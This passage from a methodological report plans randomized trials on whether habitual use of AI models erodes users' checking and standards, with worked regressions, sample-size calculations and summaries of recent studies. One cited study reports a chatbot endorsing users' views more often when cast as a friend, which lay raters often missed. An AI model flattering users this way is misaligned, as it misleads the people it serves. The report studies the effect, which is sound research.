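- Real errors keep their doubts alive, so checking lasts longer.
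- If a task is impossible to answer without a check, the assistant's reliability makes no difference to what people learn.
- People who have checked less are worse at judging new claims on their own months later, so an assistant that is always right can be a poorer teacher than one that sometimes errs.

In Trattner's simulations, learners checked an average of 16% of claims when the assistant was always right and they had been told so. They checked 40% when they had heard of errors but never seen any, and 57% when the assistant did make errors. These numbers follow from the model's assumptions. Trattner published the theory in October 2026 and has not yet tested it on people.

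Combined with the cost rule, the formula shows how quickly a user could stop checking. Suppose the bookkeeper hears that her assistant is right 80% of the time, and κ is 10. After five correct summaries in a row, her estimate of its reliability is (8 + 5) / 15, or about 87%. She now expects errors in 13% of summaries, just below the level at which checking is worthwhile, so she stops checking. If the true error rate is 20%, she has a one-in-three chance of seeing five correct summaries in a row.

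Her estimate could go wrong even if she checked every summary. In Trattner's exercise, an explanation reveals every error, but at work she learns only of the errors she catches. If 20% of summaries contain an error and she has a 70% chance of catching each one, she will find errors in 14% of summaries. If she takes 14% for the true error rate, she will calculate that a check returns 98 cents, less than the dollar it costs. Once she stops checking, she will find even fewer errors, and the assistant will seem even better. This extends Trattner's theory, which does not cover everyday use in which errors go unnoticed.

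The bookkeeper in this example checks less because she underestimates how often the assistant errs. The assistant has not improved, and she has not become less demanding. A trial could detect this by asking participants each week how many of the assistant's answers they think contain a serious error, then comparing their estimates with the audited rate. If people check less while their estimates, the stakes and the effort checking takes all stay the same, a lowered standard becomes a much more likely explanation.

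### Checking over weeks and months

No trial from 2025 or 2026 appears to have randomly assigned people to different amounts of assistant use and then logged their checking for weeks. The studies that follow people over time are observational, and most rely on self-reports.

*AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck* (Hümmer, Durner and colleagues, 2026) surveyed students and staff at a German campus three times over about six months. Each time, participants worked on four math problems, from finding 20% of 150 to maximizing a profit under constraints. They could ask ChatGPT and said whether they could prove their answers correct.

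| | First survey | Second survey | Third survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 21 | 36 | 23 |
| Asked ChatGPT about the hardest problem | 41.2% | 44.0% | 63.6% |
| Solved the hardest problem | 50.0% | 46.7% | 47.8% |
| Correct answers on all four problems | 75.0% | 76.1% | 72.3% |
| Said they could check difficult problems in general | 85.7% | 91.4% | 68.1% |

More people consulted ChatGPT about the hardest problem by the end, but no more of them solved it. The result closest to a change in verification is a 17.6-point fall in people's confidence that they could check difficult problems. But some participants left and others joined between surveys, and the share of women, for example, rose from 33% in the second survey to 61% in the third. Even if the first and third groups had come from the same population, the fall would have a standard error of about 12.5 points, so chance could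 easily explain it. The question also measured how able people felt to check, and the researchers did not record whether they did.

Hümmer and colleagues emphasize a gap between confidence and performance. In the third survey, 93.8% thought their answer to the hardest problem was correct, but only 47.8% of answers were. These percentages describe different groups. The questionnaire asked only participants who had used ChatGPT whether they thought the solution was correct, and with at most 23 participants, 93.8% must be 15 out of 16. The accuracy figure covers all 23. One summary table also gives the accuracy as 13.0%, which conflicts with the researchers' count of 11 correct answers out of 23.

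Checking can also change abruptly with the kind of work. *Less Deliberate in Teams* (2026) followed students through three individual assignments and then three team projects. On the first team project, 61.4% of students reported no checking. That share fell on the next two projects but stayed higher than on the individual assignments. A study that ended after the first project would have found a collapse in checking, even though the students may have been relying on teammates or still dividing up the work.

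Experienced users may also check differently. Anthropic analyzed millions of interactions with its AI systems, including the coding agent Claude Code. According to Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic's Claude Code*, experienced users approved fewer actions one by one but interrupted the agent more often. Counting only approvals would have made oversight seem to decline with experience. However, the experienced users may simply be the people who liked the agent enough to keep using it.

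A trial could address both problems by randomly assigning people to use the assistant daily or weekly. Researchers would log how everyone checks matched sets of risky and safe answers before the first session and after the last. If daily users' checking became less responsive to risk than weekly users' did, the difference could not be explained by easier tasks or by dissatisfied users leaving before the trial.

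## Comparing satisfaction with independently audited quality

The remaining candidate outcome measures both how good the answers were and what users thought of them, which a log of what users check does not show. Researchers take a random sample of each participant's real exchanges with the assistant, collect the participant's rating of each answer, and have independent auditors score the same answers. They then test whether participants' ratings of equally good answers rise over time, and whether they rise more in one arm than in the other.

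The software should choose which exchanges to sample and ask for a rating as soon as the participant has read the answer, because people who decide when to rate may do so mostly when an answer delights or annoys them. The auditors see the request and the answer, but not the rating, the date or the trial arm. There are no exchanges from before the first session, so the earliest sample should come from the first few sessions, when participants' standards have had little time to change.

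### Ratings at the same audited quality

Suppose researchers randomly assign bookkeepers to use a frozen assistant either daily or weekly, and sample their exchanges in weeks 1 and 8. The regression is

S = b₀ + b₁Q + b₂T + b₃D + b₄QT + b₅QD + b₆TD + b₇QTD + u + e

S is the satisfaction rating, from 1 to 7. Q is the audited quality score, from 1 to 10, minus 6. T is 0 in week 1 and 1 in week 8. D is 1 for daily users and 0 for weekly users. u is a person's general tendency to rate high or low, and e is the residual. The values below are invented.

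| Coefficient | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| b₀ | Weekly users' average rating of a quality-6 answer in week 1 | 3.0 |
| b₁ | How much their rating rises in week 1 for each extra point of quality | 0.5 |
| b₂ | Change by week 8 in weekly users' rating of a quality-6 answer | 0.1 |
| b₃ | Difference between the arms in week 1 for a quality-6 answer | 0 |
| b₄ | Change by week 8 in how steeply weekly users' ratings rise with quality | 0 |
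| b₅ | Difference between the arms in week 1 in how steeply ratings rise with quality | 0 |
| b₆ | Extra change among daily users in the rating of a quality-6 answer | 0.4 |
| b₇ | Extra change among daily users in how steeply ratings rise with quality | −0.2 |

The main result is b₆, the extra drift that comes with daily use. It applies only to answers that score 6, and calculating the extra drift for answers with higher or lower scores also requires b₇.

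| Audited quality | Week 1, both arms | Week 8, weekly users | Week 8, daily users | Extra drift with daily use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2.0 | 2.1 | 2.9 | +0.8 |
| 6 | 3.0 | 3.1 | 3.5 | +0.4 |
| 8 | 4.0 | 4.1 | 4.1 | 0 |

Daily users' ratings have risen only for mediocre and poor answers, so these users are probably overlooking flaws. If they had only lowered their threshold, their ratings should have risen by about the same amount at every level of quality. A test with saved answers could confirm that they are overlooking flaws, because their d′, a measure of how well they tell good answers from bad, should also have fallen.

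The answers have also improved. By week 8 the average audited score is 6.4 for weekly users and 7 for daily users, who have learned to ask better questions. Average satisfaction has risen from 3.0 to 3.3 in the weekly arm and 3.8 in the daily arm. If daily users still rated answers as weekly users do, their average would be 3.6. Better answers therefore explain 0.3 points of the 0.5-point difference between the arms, and more generous rating explains the other 0.2.

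This comparison can be biased even in a randomized trial, because the amount of use can also change which tasks people bring to the assistant. Daily users might ask harder tax questions and be pleased with an answer that auditors score only a 6. Auditors can record the type and difficulty of each task so that researchers can adjust for them, but they will probably miss some differences. Having participants rate saved answers avoids this problem, but real exchanges are still worth sampling to check whether a shift found in the test carries over to ordinary work.

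To rule out a change in how people use the rating scale, researchers can run a similar regression on whether the participant would send the answer as it stands.

### Why subtracting the scores is weaker

Subtracting the audited score from the rating and checking whether the gap grows is simpler, but it works only if one extra point of quality earns exactly one extra point of satisfaction. In the example it earns half a point, so the gap shrinks whenever the answers improve, even if nobody's standards change.

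Daily users' ratings rose by 0.8 and their audited quality rose by 1.0, so their gap fell by 0.2. For weekly users, ratings rose by 0.3 and quality by 0.4, so the gap fell by 0.1. Daily users have become more generous, but the change in their gap makes them look slightly harsher. Rescaling the ratings to the audit's range multiplies their changes by 1.5, and the gap then grows by 0.2 for daily users and 0.05 for weekly users. The direction of the finding therefore depends on an arbitrary choice of units. The regression avoids this by estimating from the data how much satisfaction rises with each point of quality.

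Errors in the audit also make users seem to overrate whatever the auditors scored lowest. Suppose two answers both deserve a 6 and a participant rates them equally, but one auditor gives the first a 5 and another gives the second a 7. The gap between rating and audit score is then two points larger for the first answer. Random errors like these cancel out in an arm's average gap, but they distort any comparison of good answers with bad ones.

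Random errors in Q also bias the regression, making ratings appear to depend less on quality than they do. Suppose nobody's standards have changed, and 70% of the variation in audit scores reflects true differences in quality. The estimate of b₁ is then 0.35 when the true value is 0.5. If quality rises by 0.6 points more in the daily arm, ratings there rise by an extra 0.3, but quality accounts for only 0.21 of this in the regression, and the other 0.09 looks like a lowered standard.

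Averaging the scores of two independent auditors would cut the false drift to about 0.05. Double scoring also lets researchers estimate the noise in the audit and correct the slope for it. Without a correction, users in the arm whose answers improved more will tend to look more lenient than they are.

### Stars that lost their meaning

Ratings in online marketplaces have risen much faster than raters' satisfaction. *Reputation Inflation* (Filippas, Horton and Golden, 2020) studied a large online labor market where employers rate freelancers from 1 to 5 stars. The average rating rose from 3.74 at the start of 2007 to 4.85 in May 2016, and the share of perfect ratings rose from 33% to 85%. Ratings also rose in four other marketplaces.

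The researchers had no audit of the freelancers' work, so they used employers' written comments as a second measure of satisfaction. They trained a model on comments from an early period to predict star ratings from the text, then used it to estimate how many stars would have accompanied each later comment in that early period. These estimates rose over time, but much less than the actual ratings, and the researchers attribute more than half of the increase in ratings to inflation. Employers who called the work "terrible" gave it an average of 1.4 stars in 2008 and 2.4 in 2015.

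A trial of assistants can use the same method with audit scores in place of comments. In the example, the week 1 ratings predict a week 8 average of 3.5 for daily users and 3.2 for weekly users. The actual averages are 3.8 and 3.3. They exceed the predictions by 0.3 points for daily users and 0.1 for weekly users, a difference of 0.2 points, as in the regression.

The labor market's ratings seem to have risen mainly because employers did not want to harm freelancers. For a time, the platform also collected private feedback, hidden from freelancers and other employers. These private scores fell while public scores for the same contracts rose. Of the employers who privately said they would definitely not hire the freelancer again, 28.4% publicly gave at least four stars. When the platform began publishing averages of the private scores, the private scores began to rise too.

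Most users have less reason to protect an assistant than to protect a freelancer, though many participants in the trial by Kirk and colleagues chose to say goodbye to their chatbot. Researchers can reduce any pressure to inflate ratings by telling participants that nobody will use their ratings to change or withdraw the assistant. Rewording the rating question can also help. *Designing Informative Rating Systems* (2018) describes a randomized trial on a large online labor market in which new questions, with mostly positive phrases as answer options, curbed rating inflation and made the ratings more informative.

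Private feedback and written comments are still the employer's judgments. If employers had become more tolerant of weak work, their comments could have become kinder too, and Filippas and colleagues note that their method would then understate inflation. Independent audit scores avoid this problem because they don't come from the employer.

### Feeling faster and being faster

People can also misjudge an assistant's effect on something as concrete as how long a task takes. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial conducted for METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems. Sixteen developers worked on 246 tasks in software projects they knew well. The researchers randomly assigned each task to either allow or forbid the use of AI.

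| | Effect of allowing AI on completion time |
|---|---|
| Developers' forecast before the tasks | −24% |
| Developers' estimate after the study | −20% |
| Estimate from times recorded for each task | +19% |

A task that took 100 minutes without AI would have taken 119 minutes with it, but the developers believed it took about 80. They had forecast a similar speedup before the study, so the experience barely changed their minds. The recorded times were also the developers' own reports of how long each task took, though researchers could check how they worked using screen recordings. Their reports on individual tasks therefore differed greatly from their overall estimate at the end. A trial of standards should likewise collect ratings of individual answers and not rely on a general impression at the end.

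The developers misjudged their speed, but this does not mean they had started to accept worse code. Other developers typically reviewed the work, and the projects had high standards.

The slowdown itself is probably out of date. METR began a second experiment in August 2025 with 57 developers. METR (2026) estimated that AI reduced completion time by 18% for developers from the first study, with a confidence interval from a 38% reduction to a 9% increase. For new participants, the estimated reduction was 4%, with an interval from a 15% reduction to a 9% increase.

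Both figures probably understate the benefit. In *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) explain that more developers were declining to take part because they did not want to work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of participants also withheld some tasks they did not want to do unaided. A trial of user standards could similarly lose the keenest users if one arm had to give up its assistant, which is a good reason to compare daily with weekly use instead.

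Self-reports have become much more favorable. Between February and April 2026, METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers, whose median estimate was that AI made them three times as fast. They gave lower median estimates, between 1.4 and 2 times, for how much more valuable their work had become. METR's own staff reported the smallest gains in value, perhaps because they knew about the earlier gap between perception and measurement. Seven respondents reported at least a tenfold gain on two or more questions about value. METR could look at public work from two of them and was confident that both had overstated the gain.

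METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which participants were randomly given one of two Anthropic models, Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. They had eight hours of active work to make a program for training a language model run faster. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. This main result does not depend on self-reports or anyone's standards, because a computer can time the program. Asking the same participants how well they thought they had done would allow a direct comparison of perceived and measured performance with recent models.

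### What lay raters miss

The quality of advice is harder to measure than speed, and ordinary users and specialists may judge it differently. In *What Users Cannot See*, Chi, Ganesan and colleagues (2026) collected GPT-5.6's replies to Reddit posts by people who were venting or asking for advice. The model answered each post once without special instructions, once as a close friend and once as a therapist. Both roles made its replies more comforting. As a friend, it more often endorsed the writer's view of events or of other people, while as a therapist it more often offered another way of seeing them.

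The researchers then asked 94 adults to rate some of these replies and identify what each one did. Two clinically trained experts separately coded 60 of the replies. The two experts agreed on 30 instances of endorsement, and a majority of lay raters noticed only 18 of them (60%). The raters found the replies about equally helpful on a scale from 0 to 4, with averages of 2.87 for the friend, 2.78 for the therapist and 2.73 without instructions.

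Satisfaction can therefore stay flat when an assistant's behavior changes in ways that specialists would want to know about. But endorsing a user's view is not always a flaw, since a user who says a friend treated them badly may be right. The raters were also reading about other people's problems, and people seeking help with their own might notice more, or might be even happier to hear that they are right.

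Smaller and older studies of medical answers show similar gaps. In *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026), five physicians gave three chatbots clearly different scores, while ten lay raters gave all three similarly positive ratings. *People over trust AI-generated medical responses* (2024) reports that 300 non-experts rated low-accuracy AI answers about as highly as doctors' answers.

Users can also be less satisfied when something has improved. In *Directional AI Advice* (2026), patients with access to a chatbot were less satisfied with their visit to the doctor and reported significantly worse communication, although physicians found them better prepared. These patients may have expected more of their doctors, but the researchers suggest that physicians may also have been less polite to patients who seemed knowledgeable.

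### Choosing auditors

When researchers can test an answer, a test is the best way to audit it. They can recalculate a tax bill or run a piece of code, and the same work will get the same result in week 8 as in week 1. But a test covers only what its designers thought of. A correct tax bill can come with an explanation that no client would understand, so most real exchanges also need a judge.

Experts can judge much more, though they often disagree. In *Human vs. artificial intelligence*, three evaluators with different levels of experience compared answers from physicians and a chatbot to 70 questions about medication. They agreed almost perfectly on which answer was better, but the most experienced evaluator found factual errors in 39 of the chatbot's answers, while the other two found them in 32 and 23. If one of these evaluators had audited week 1 and another week 8, the difference between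 them would have looked like a change in the assistant. Each auditor should therefore score the same share of answers from every arm and week.

AI graders can score far more exchanges than experts can. Chi and colleagues compared two such graders with the experts and the lay raters, using a measure of agreement that is 1 when raters agree perfectly and 0 when they agree no more than they would by chance.

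| Raters compared | Comfort | Offering another view | Endorsement |
|---|---|---|---|
| One expert with the other | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.40 |
| One AI grader with the other | 0.76 | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| AI graders with the experts' average | 0.67–0.72 | 0.65–0.71 | 0.63–0.65 |
| Lay average with the experts' average | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.41 |

On endorsement, the AI graders agreed with the experts' average more than the experts agreed with each other. Averaging two experts removes some of their individual errors, so this result does not show that the AI graders are better judges than the experts. The AI graders also agreed with each other more than with the experts on every measure, so they may tend to make the same mistakes, which adding a second AI grader would not reveal.

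A grader can rank answers well and still be too imprecise to score a single answer. *When Should a Virtual Patient Ask?* (2026) compared four recent AI models with nursing experts on 40 cases. On one criterion, the models' rankings had correlations of 0.63 to 0.79 with the experts', but their average errors were 0.5 to 0.9 points on a five-point scale. Random errors of this size can average out over many exchanges, but errors that differ between the trial's arms do more harm. For example, a grader might reward detailed requests, which daily users could be more likely to write.

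In a practical audit, one frozen AI grader would score every sampled exchange, and experts would score a random subset from each arm and week. Researchers could use the experts' scores to check whether the grader was equally accurate across arms and weeks, and to correct its scores. The grader should come from a different developer than the assistant, in case it favors answers that resemble its own.

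Auditors' own standards can drift, as the votes on Chatbot Arena did. After reading hundreds of mediocre tax summaries, an auditor may start giving a 7 to a summary that would once have earned a 6. If auditors score answers during the trial, their growing leniency will look like an improvement in the assistant and hide a similar drift among users. It is better to have them score answers from all weeks in random order after the trial ends. Repeating some answers at intervals can measure any drift, much as frozen reference pairs do for Arena votes. Answers with planted errors would show whether the auditors are still reading carefully.

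Experts should not know whether a person or an AI wrote the answers they rate. *People over trust AI-generated medical responses* found that experts rated AI answers higher when they did not know the source. Experts who use assistants every day may have adapted just as the participants have, so it would help to include some who rarely use them.

### Needs that only the user can judge

A bookkeeper may rate a blunt letter highly because she knows the client complains about long ones, while an auditor who doesn't know this may give it a low score. Her better knowledge of the client would then appear as leniency in a regression of her ratings on audited quality. As she learns to ask for what her clients like, her ratings could rise at the same audited quality because the letters suit those clients better.

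Huang, Cecil and colleagues (2026) point out in *Factors Shaping Trust and Satisfaction With AI Medical Chatbots* that experts define most of the criteria for judging medical chatbots, and that researchers have not tested whether these match what users need. Adopting users' criteria instead would bring back the problem of lowered standards, since those criteria can change with use. Judging answers by their manner is especially risky. According to *Mapping applications and evaluations of LLM-enabled AI chatbots for health purposes*, answers that people rated as more empathetic were sometimes further from scientific consensus and potentially more harmful. Auditors should score manner separately from accuracy, so that researchers can see which one users reward.

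Participants can write a sentence about what they need before they see each sampled answer, and auditors then use that sentence when they score the answer. Asking for it will make some people think harder about their task, but this will happen in both arms.

Participants can also set goals before the trial starts. The bookkeeper might write that letters should go out the same day, clients should not need to call for an explanation, and no tax summary should omit an exception that applies to the client. At the end, independent evaluators check how well her finished work meets these goals. Unlike the then-test, this does not depend on how she remembers or judges the first week. It also covers what she did with the assistant's answers, so mistakes she corrected count in her favor and mistakes she let through count against her.

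A participant's goals may change for good reasons during the trial, so researchers should record any new ones and report performance on both the original and the new goals. Most people in *PRISM-X* still endorsed what they had said about AI two years earlier, so goals set eight weeks earlier should usually remain relevant.

### Reading the outcomes together

The table shows the change expected among daily users, compared with weekly users, if only one explanation applies. "Rating at fixed quality" is the average rating of answers with the same audited score.

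| Explanation | Satisfaction | Audited quality | Rating at fixed quality | d′ | Checking on risky items | Performance on goals stated before the trial |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real benefit | Up | Up | Same | Same | Same | Up |
| Lowered threshold | Up | Same | Up | Same | Same or down | Same or down |
| Lost discrimination | Up | Same | Up, mostly for bad answers | Down | Same or down | Down |
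| Raised threshold | Down | Same | Down | Same | Same or up | Same or up |
| Sensible trust in a better assistant | Up | Up | Same or up | Same | Down | Up |

Only lost discrimination predicts a lower d′, and only a raised threshold predicts lower satisfaction. Identifying real benefit, a lowered threshold or sensible trust takes more than one column. For example, unchanged audited quality rules out real benefit and sensible trust, but d′ is still needed to tell a lowered threshold from lost discrimination. Real benefit and sensible trust differ clearly only in checking.

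The hardest case to interpret is one where the answers improve and daily users also lower their threshold, because all six columns can then look the same as they do for sensible trust. The test with saved answers can help separate the two. Everyone in that test knows the same error rate and stakes, so sensible trust should no longer make daily users more lenient than weekly users.

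## How many participants and how many weeks a trial needs

A trial of user standards needs enough people to tell a real change from chance, and enough weeks for the change to happen. Researchers can calculate the number of people once they choose the smallest effect they want to detect. The number of weeks is harder to settle because it depends on how fast standards change. The best measurements of that speed come from Chatbot Arena, whose visitors compare many models instead of using one assistant.

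### The basic calculation

For two arms of equal size, the number of people needed in each is

n = 2(z₁₋α/₂ + z₁₋β)²(1 − ρ²) / d²

*d* is the effect size, the difference between the arms' averages divided by the standard deviation of the outcome. ρ is the correlation between participants' scores at the start and at the end. The z terms depend on how much error the researchers will tolerate. The first term is 1.96 at 5% significance, which means a 5% risk of finding an effect when there is none. The second is 0.84 at 80% statistical power, which means an 80% chance of detecting an effect of size *d* if it exists. With these values, the formula simplifies to about 15.7(1 − ρ²)/d².

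| Effect size *d* | No baseline score | ρ = 0.5 | ρ = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 63 | 47 | 32 |
| 0.3 | 174 | 131 | 89 |
| 0.2 | 392 | 294 | 200 |
| 0.1 | 1,570 | 1,177 | 800 |

Halving the effect size a trial must detect quadruples the number of participants it needs. Measuring a baseline score reduces that number, because much of the variation between participants at the end existed at the start. A participant who is stricter than most in week 0 will probably be stricter in week 12 too, and a regression that includes the week 0 score removes the variation that score predicts.

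The factor 1 − ρ² comes from *A simple sample size formula for analysis of covariance* (Borm, Fransen and Lemmens, 2007). In the paper's example, an arthritis trial with *d* = 0.5 and ρ = 0.7 needs 126 patients in total if researchers compare only final scores, 76 if they compare changes from baseline, and 64 if they adjust for baseline by regression. Subtracting the baseline is worse than ignoring it when ρ is below 0.5, because it then adds more noise than it removes.

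A pilot study can estimate the correlation ρ precisely enough to plan a trial, but not the effect size *d*. With 120 people in two arms, the standard error is about 0.05 for a correlation of 0.7 but about 0.18 for *d*, so a true effect of 0.2 could easily be estimated as zero or 0.5. Researchers should therefore choose *d* by asking how large a change would matter.

### What earlier trials could have detected

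The same formula gives the smallest effect that each earlier trial had an 80% chance of detecting. The participant counts are approximate and assume equal dropout across arms.

| Comparison | People per arm at the end | Detectable *d*, no baseline | Detectable *d*, ρ = 0.7 | Reported *d* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replika or word games | 78 | 0.45 | 0.32 | No difference detected |
| Flourish or waiting list | 175 | 0.30 | 0.21 | 0.33 for positive feelings |
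| ChatGPT by voice or by text | 327 | 0.22 | 0.16 | About 0.05 for loneliness in the March version |
| Chatbot with or without memory | 331 | 0.22 | 0.16 | 0.05 for accepting impossible suggestions |
| Warm or cold chatbot | 728 | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.00 for emotional health, 0.04 for social health |

Most of the reported effects are too small for the trials to have detected reliably. In the OpenAI and MIT trial by Fang and colleagues, participants' first loneliness scores predicted their last scores unusually well, with a coefficient of 0.88. If the correlation between the two scores (ρ) was also about 0.88, the trial could have reliably detected a difference as small as 0.08 points on the four-point scale between two ways of talking to ChatGPT. The March version of the paper reported differences of 0.03 and 0.04 points between voice and text. Reliably detecting a difference of 0.04 points would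 take about 1,300 people for each way of talking.

None of these trials measured user standards, so their effects are only a rough guide. They suggest planning for an effect of *d* = 0.1 to 0.2, since a trial that could detect only effects of 0.4 or larger would probably find nothing.

### Dropout

If 15% of participants drop out, a trial that needs 200 people per arm at the end has to enroll about 235. Enrolling more people makes up for the lost numbers, but the arms may still become unbalanced. Suppose 10% of daily users leave, nobody leaves the weekly arm, and the leavers' thresholds are half a standard deviation above everyone else's. The daily arm's average threshold then falls by 0.05 standard deviations, even though no individual's threshold has changed. If 40% leave, it falls by 0.2, which is as large as the effect the trial was designed to detect.

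Strict rules about who counts as a participant can have the same result. Fang and colleagues excluded people who missed the daily task three days in a row, averaged fewer than ten messages per session, or did not complete certain surveys within 72 hours of receiving them. Someone bored by the neutral voice might send fewer messages and so be dropped from that arm's results. Kirk and colleagues were more lenient and let people miss one session a week. A trial of standards should invite everyone to the final test, including people who stopped using the assistant weeks earlier.

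### People who don't follow their assignment

Some participants assigned no assistant will use AI anyway, and some assigned an assistant will ignore it. If 90% of the assistant arm and 20% of the no-assistant arm use one, the difference in exposure is 70 percentage points, and an effect of 0.2 shrinks to 0.14 in the comparison between arms.

Sealed Envelope's *Power (sample size) calculators* adjust for participants who in effect get the other arm's treatment by multiplying the sample size by 10,000/(100 − c₁ − c₂)², where c₁ and c₂ are the percentages of such participants in each arm. If these are 20% and 10%, the multiplier is 2.04, and the number of people needed per arm rises from 235 to 480.

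The 20% could be optimistic. In its second developer experiment, METR found some developers were less likely to finish tasks when they could not use AI, and one finished none of those tasks. METR had also cut pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made people less willing to work without AI. It is now considering shorter, more intensive experiments, possibly with higher pay, and assigning fixed tasks instead of letting developers choose them.

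Akbulut and colleagues adjusted for how much outside AI participants used, and their results held up, which is reassuring. But this adjustment cannot replace the comparison between arms as assigned, because outside use happens after randomization and the assigned chatbot can affect it. For example, people given a poor assistant may turn to a better one because their standards are high.

### Several outcomes and subgroups

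Testing more outcomes raises the chance of a false positive. With three primary outcomes, a simple correction divides the 5% significance threshold by three, which raises the required sample by a third. Akbulut and colleagues planned for 380 people per arm to detect a *d* of 0.30 with at least 90% power. The formula gives 234 per arm without any correction and 380 at a threshold of about 0.4%, so their adjusted, stricter threshold probably explains much of the difference.

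Researchers can avoid needing extra participants to correct for multiple tests by testing outcomes in an order they have registered in advance. They test the first at the full 5% level and go on to the next only if the result is significant.

Testing whether an effect differs between subgroups takes many more participants. To find out whether daily use affects newcomers more than experienced users, researchers estimate the effect in each group and subtract one from the other. Each estimate uses half the people, so the difference has twice the standard error of the overall effect. Brookes, Whitely and colleagues (2004), in *Subgroup analyses in randomized trials*, calculated that a trial with 80% power for its overall effect has only 29% power for an interaction of the same size, and needs four times as many people to reach 80% for the interaction. Interactions are often smaller than main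 effects. *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction* (2023) assumes an interaction half as large as the main effect, which gives the multiplier in its title.

| Added requirement | People per arm |
|---|---|
| Detect *d* = 0.2 with ρ = 0.7 | 200 |
| 15% drop out | 235 |
| Exposure differs by only 70 points | 480 |
| Three primary outcomes | 640 |
| Detect an interaction as large as the main effect | 2,560 |
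| Detect an interaction half as large | 10,250 |

### Noise in one person's test

The saved-answer test produces two scores, discrimination (d′) and the criterion (c). Both are noisy for any one person. The variance of d′ is approximately

H(1 − H) / [G · φ(z(H))²] + F(1 − F) / [B · φ(z(F))²]

where H and F are the shares of good and bad answers the person accepts, G and B are the numbers of good and bad answers in the test, and φ is the height of the bell curve at that point. With 20 answers of each kind, H = 0.80 and F = 0.30, the terms are 0.102 and 0.087. They add up to 0.189, so the standard error is 0.43. A bookkeeper with a true d′ of 1.37 could easily score anywhere from 0.5 to 2.2.

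To plan for a fall of 0.1 in average d′, researchers also need to know how much people truly differ. Suppose that true d′ has a standard deviation of 0.5, and that people's true values in week 0 and week 12 correlate at 0.8. The calculation has three steps:

1. The variance of measured scores is 0.25 + 0.189 = 0.439.
2. Noise weakens the correlation between the two tests to 0.8 × 0.25 / 0.439 = 0.46.
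3. The number of people per arm is 15.7 × 0.439 × (1 − 0.46²) / 0.1², or about 546.

A trial would need about 410 participants if the standard deviation is 0.3 and about 800 if it is 0.8. A pilot could narrow this range.

The criterion can be measured more precisely than d′ because its formula halves the sum of z(H) and z(F), which makes its standard error half as large, about 0.22. The table gives the number of people needed per arm to detect a difference of 0.1, assuming both scores vary equally between people.

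| Score | 20 good and 20 bad answers | 40 good and 40 bad answers |
|---|---|---|
| Discrimination, d′ | 546 | 359 |
| Criterion, c | 255 | 200 |

Longer tests help d′ more because it has more noise to remove, but tired participants may stop reading carefully.

If the bookkeeper's c fell by 0.1, she would accept about 34 of every 100 bad summaries instead of 30. If she handles 500 summaries a year and one in five is bad, three or four more errors would reach her clients each year. A firm might well want to know about a change of that size, and a smaller one would be hard to distinguish from noise at any reasonable cost.

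### Why extra weeks help

If standards change gradually, a longer trial gives the arms more time to move apart. It also measures each person's rate of change more precisely. Raudenbush and Liu (2001), in *Effects of Study Duration, Frequency of Observation, and Sample Size on Power*, fit a straight line to each person's scores and compare the average slopes of the two arms. With M evenly spaced measurements, *f* of them per week, the sampling variance of one person's slope is

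V = 12σ²f² / [(M + 1)M(M − 1)]

where σ² is the variance of the noise in a single measurement. Five weekly measurements give σ²/10 and thirteen give σ²/182, so extending a trial from 4 to 12 weeks makes this variance about 18 times smaller.

The required sample shrinks by less than 18-fold because people's true slopes also differ. Each arm needs about 15.7(τ + V)/*b*² people, where τ is the variance of the true slopes and *b* is the difference between the arms' average slopes.

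Suppose that daily use, compared with weekly use, changes the share of saved answers that people reject by about 0.4 percentage points a week. This is the same size as the monthly rise of about 1.7 points that Chen and colleagues found in rejections on Chatbot Arena. Assume also that people's true rates of change have a standard deviation of 1 point a week, and that each weekly score has noise of 10 points, roughly what a test of 20 answers would give.

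| Duration | Weekly measurements | Difference between arms at the end | V | People per arm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 weeks | 5 | 1.6 points | 10 | 1,079 |
| 12 weeks | 13 | 4.8 points | 0.55 | 152 |
| 26 weeks | 27 | 10.4 points | 0.06 | 104 |

A one-month trial would need ten times as many participants as a six-month trial. Nearly all of the reduction comes in the first 12 weeks, because by then measurement noise matters less than the true differences between people. Even with unlimited measurement, a trial would still need 98 people per arm.

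Testing participants more often does little to make up for a shorter trial. A four-week trial with thirteen tests would still require 583 people per arm. Raudenbush and Liu found the same in a planned study of tolerance of antisocial behavior among 238 adolescents. With five measurements, the study would have 31% power over two years, 61% over four, and 80% over eight.

Participants don't need a test every week either. Two tests of 40 answers, 12 weeks apart, would require 166 people per arm, only slightly more than thirteen weekly tests of 20 answers would. They would also give people fewer chances to learn from the test. Researchers with other assumptions can use Kelley's *ss.power.pcm*, an R function that does Raudenbush and Liu's calculation.

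### When a longer trial stops helping

These figures assume that standards keep changing at the same rate. Adaptation-level theory predicts that change slows as people get used to an assistant. The ratings of warm and cold chatbots in the trial by Kirk and colleagues would fit an adjustment of about 5% of the remaining gap per session, if adaptation explains them at all. For that speed and a slower one of 2%, the next table shows how much of the eventual change daily users would have reached and how far ahead of weekly users they would be.

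| Speed of adjustment | Measure | 4 weeks | 8 weeks | 12 weeks | 26 weeks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% per session | Change reached by daily users | 64% | 87% | 95% | 100% |
| 5% per session | Lead over weekly users | 46% | 53% | 49% | 26% |
| 2% per session | Change reached by daily users | 33% | 55% | 70% | 93% |
| 2% per session | Lead over weekly users | 25% | 41% | 49% | 52% |

"Daily" means five sessions a week, and only sessions with the assistant count as experience. If people adjust quickly, weekly users catch up, and the difference between the two groups is much smaller at six months than at 12 weeks. If they adjust slowly, a one-month trial ends too early. Twelve weeks works about equally well at both speeds, but the difference between daily and weekly users is then only half of the eventual change. This is a good reason to include an arm with no assistant, whose members don't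 catch up in this way.

### Drift that affects both arms

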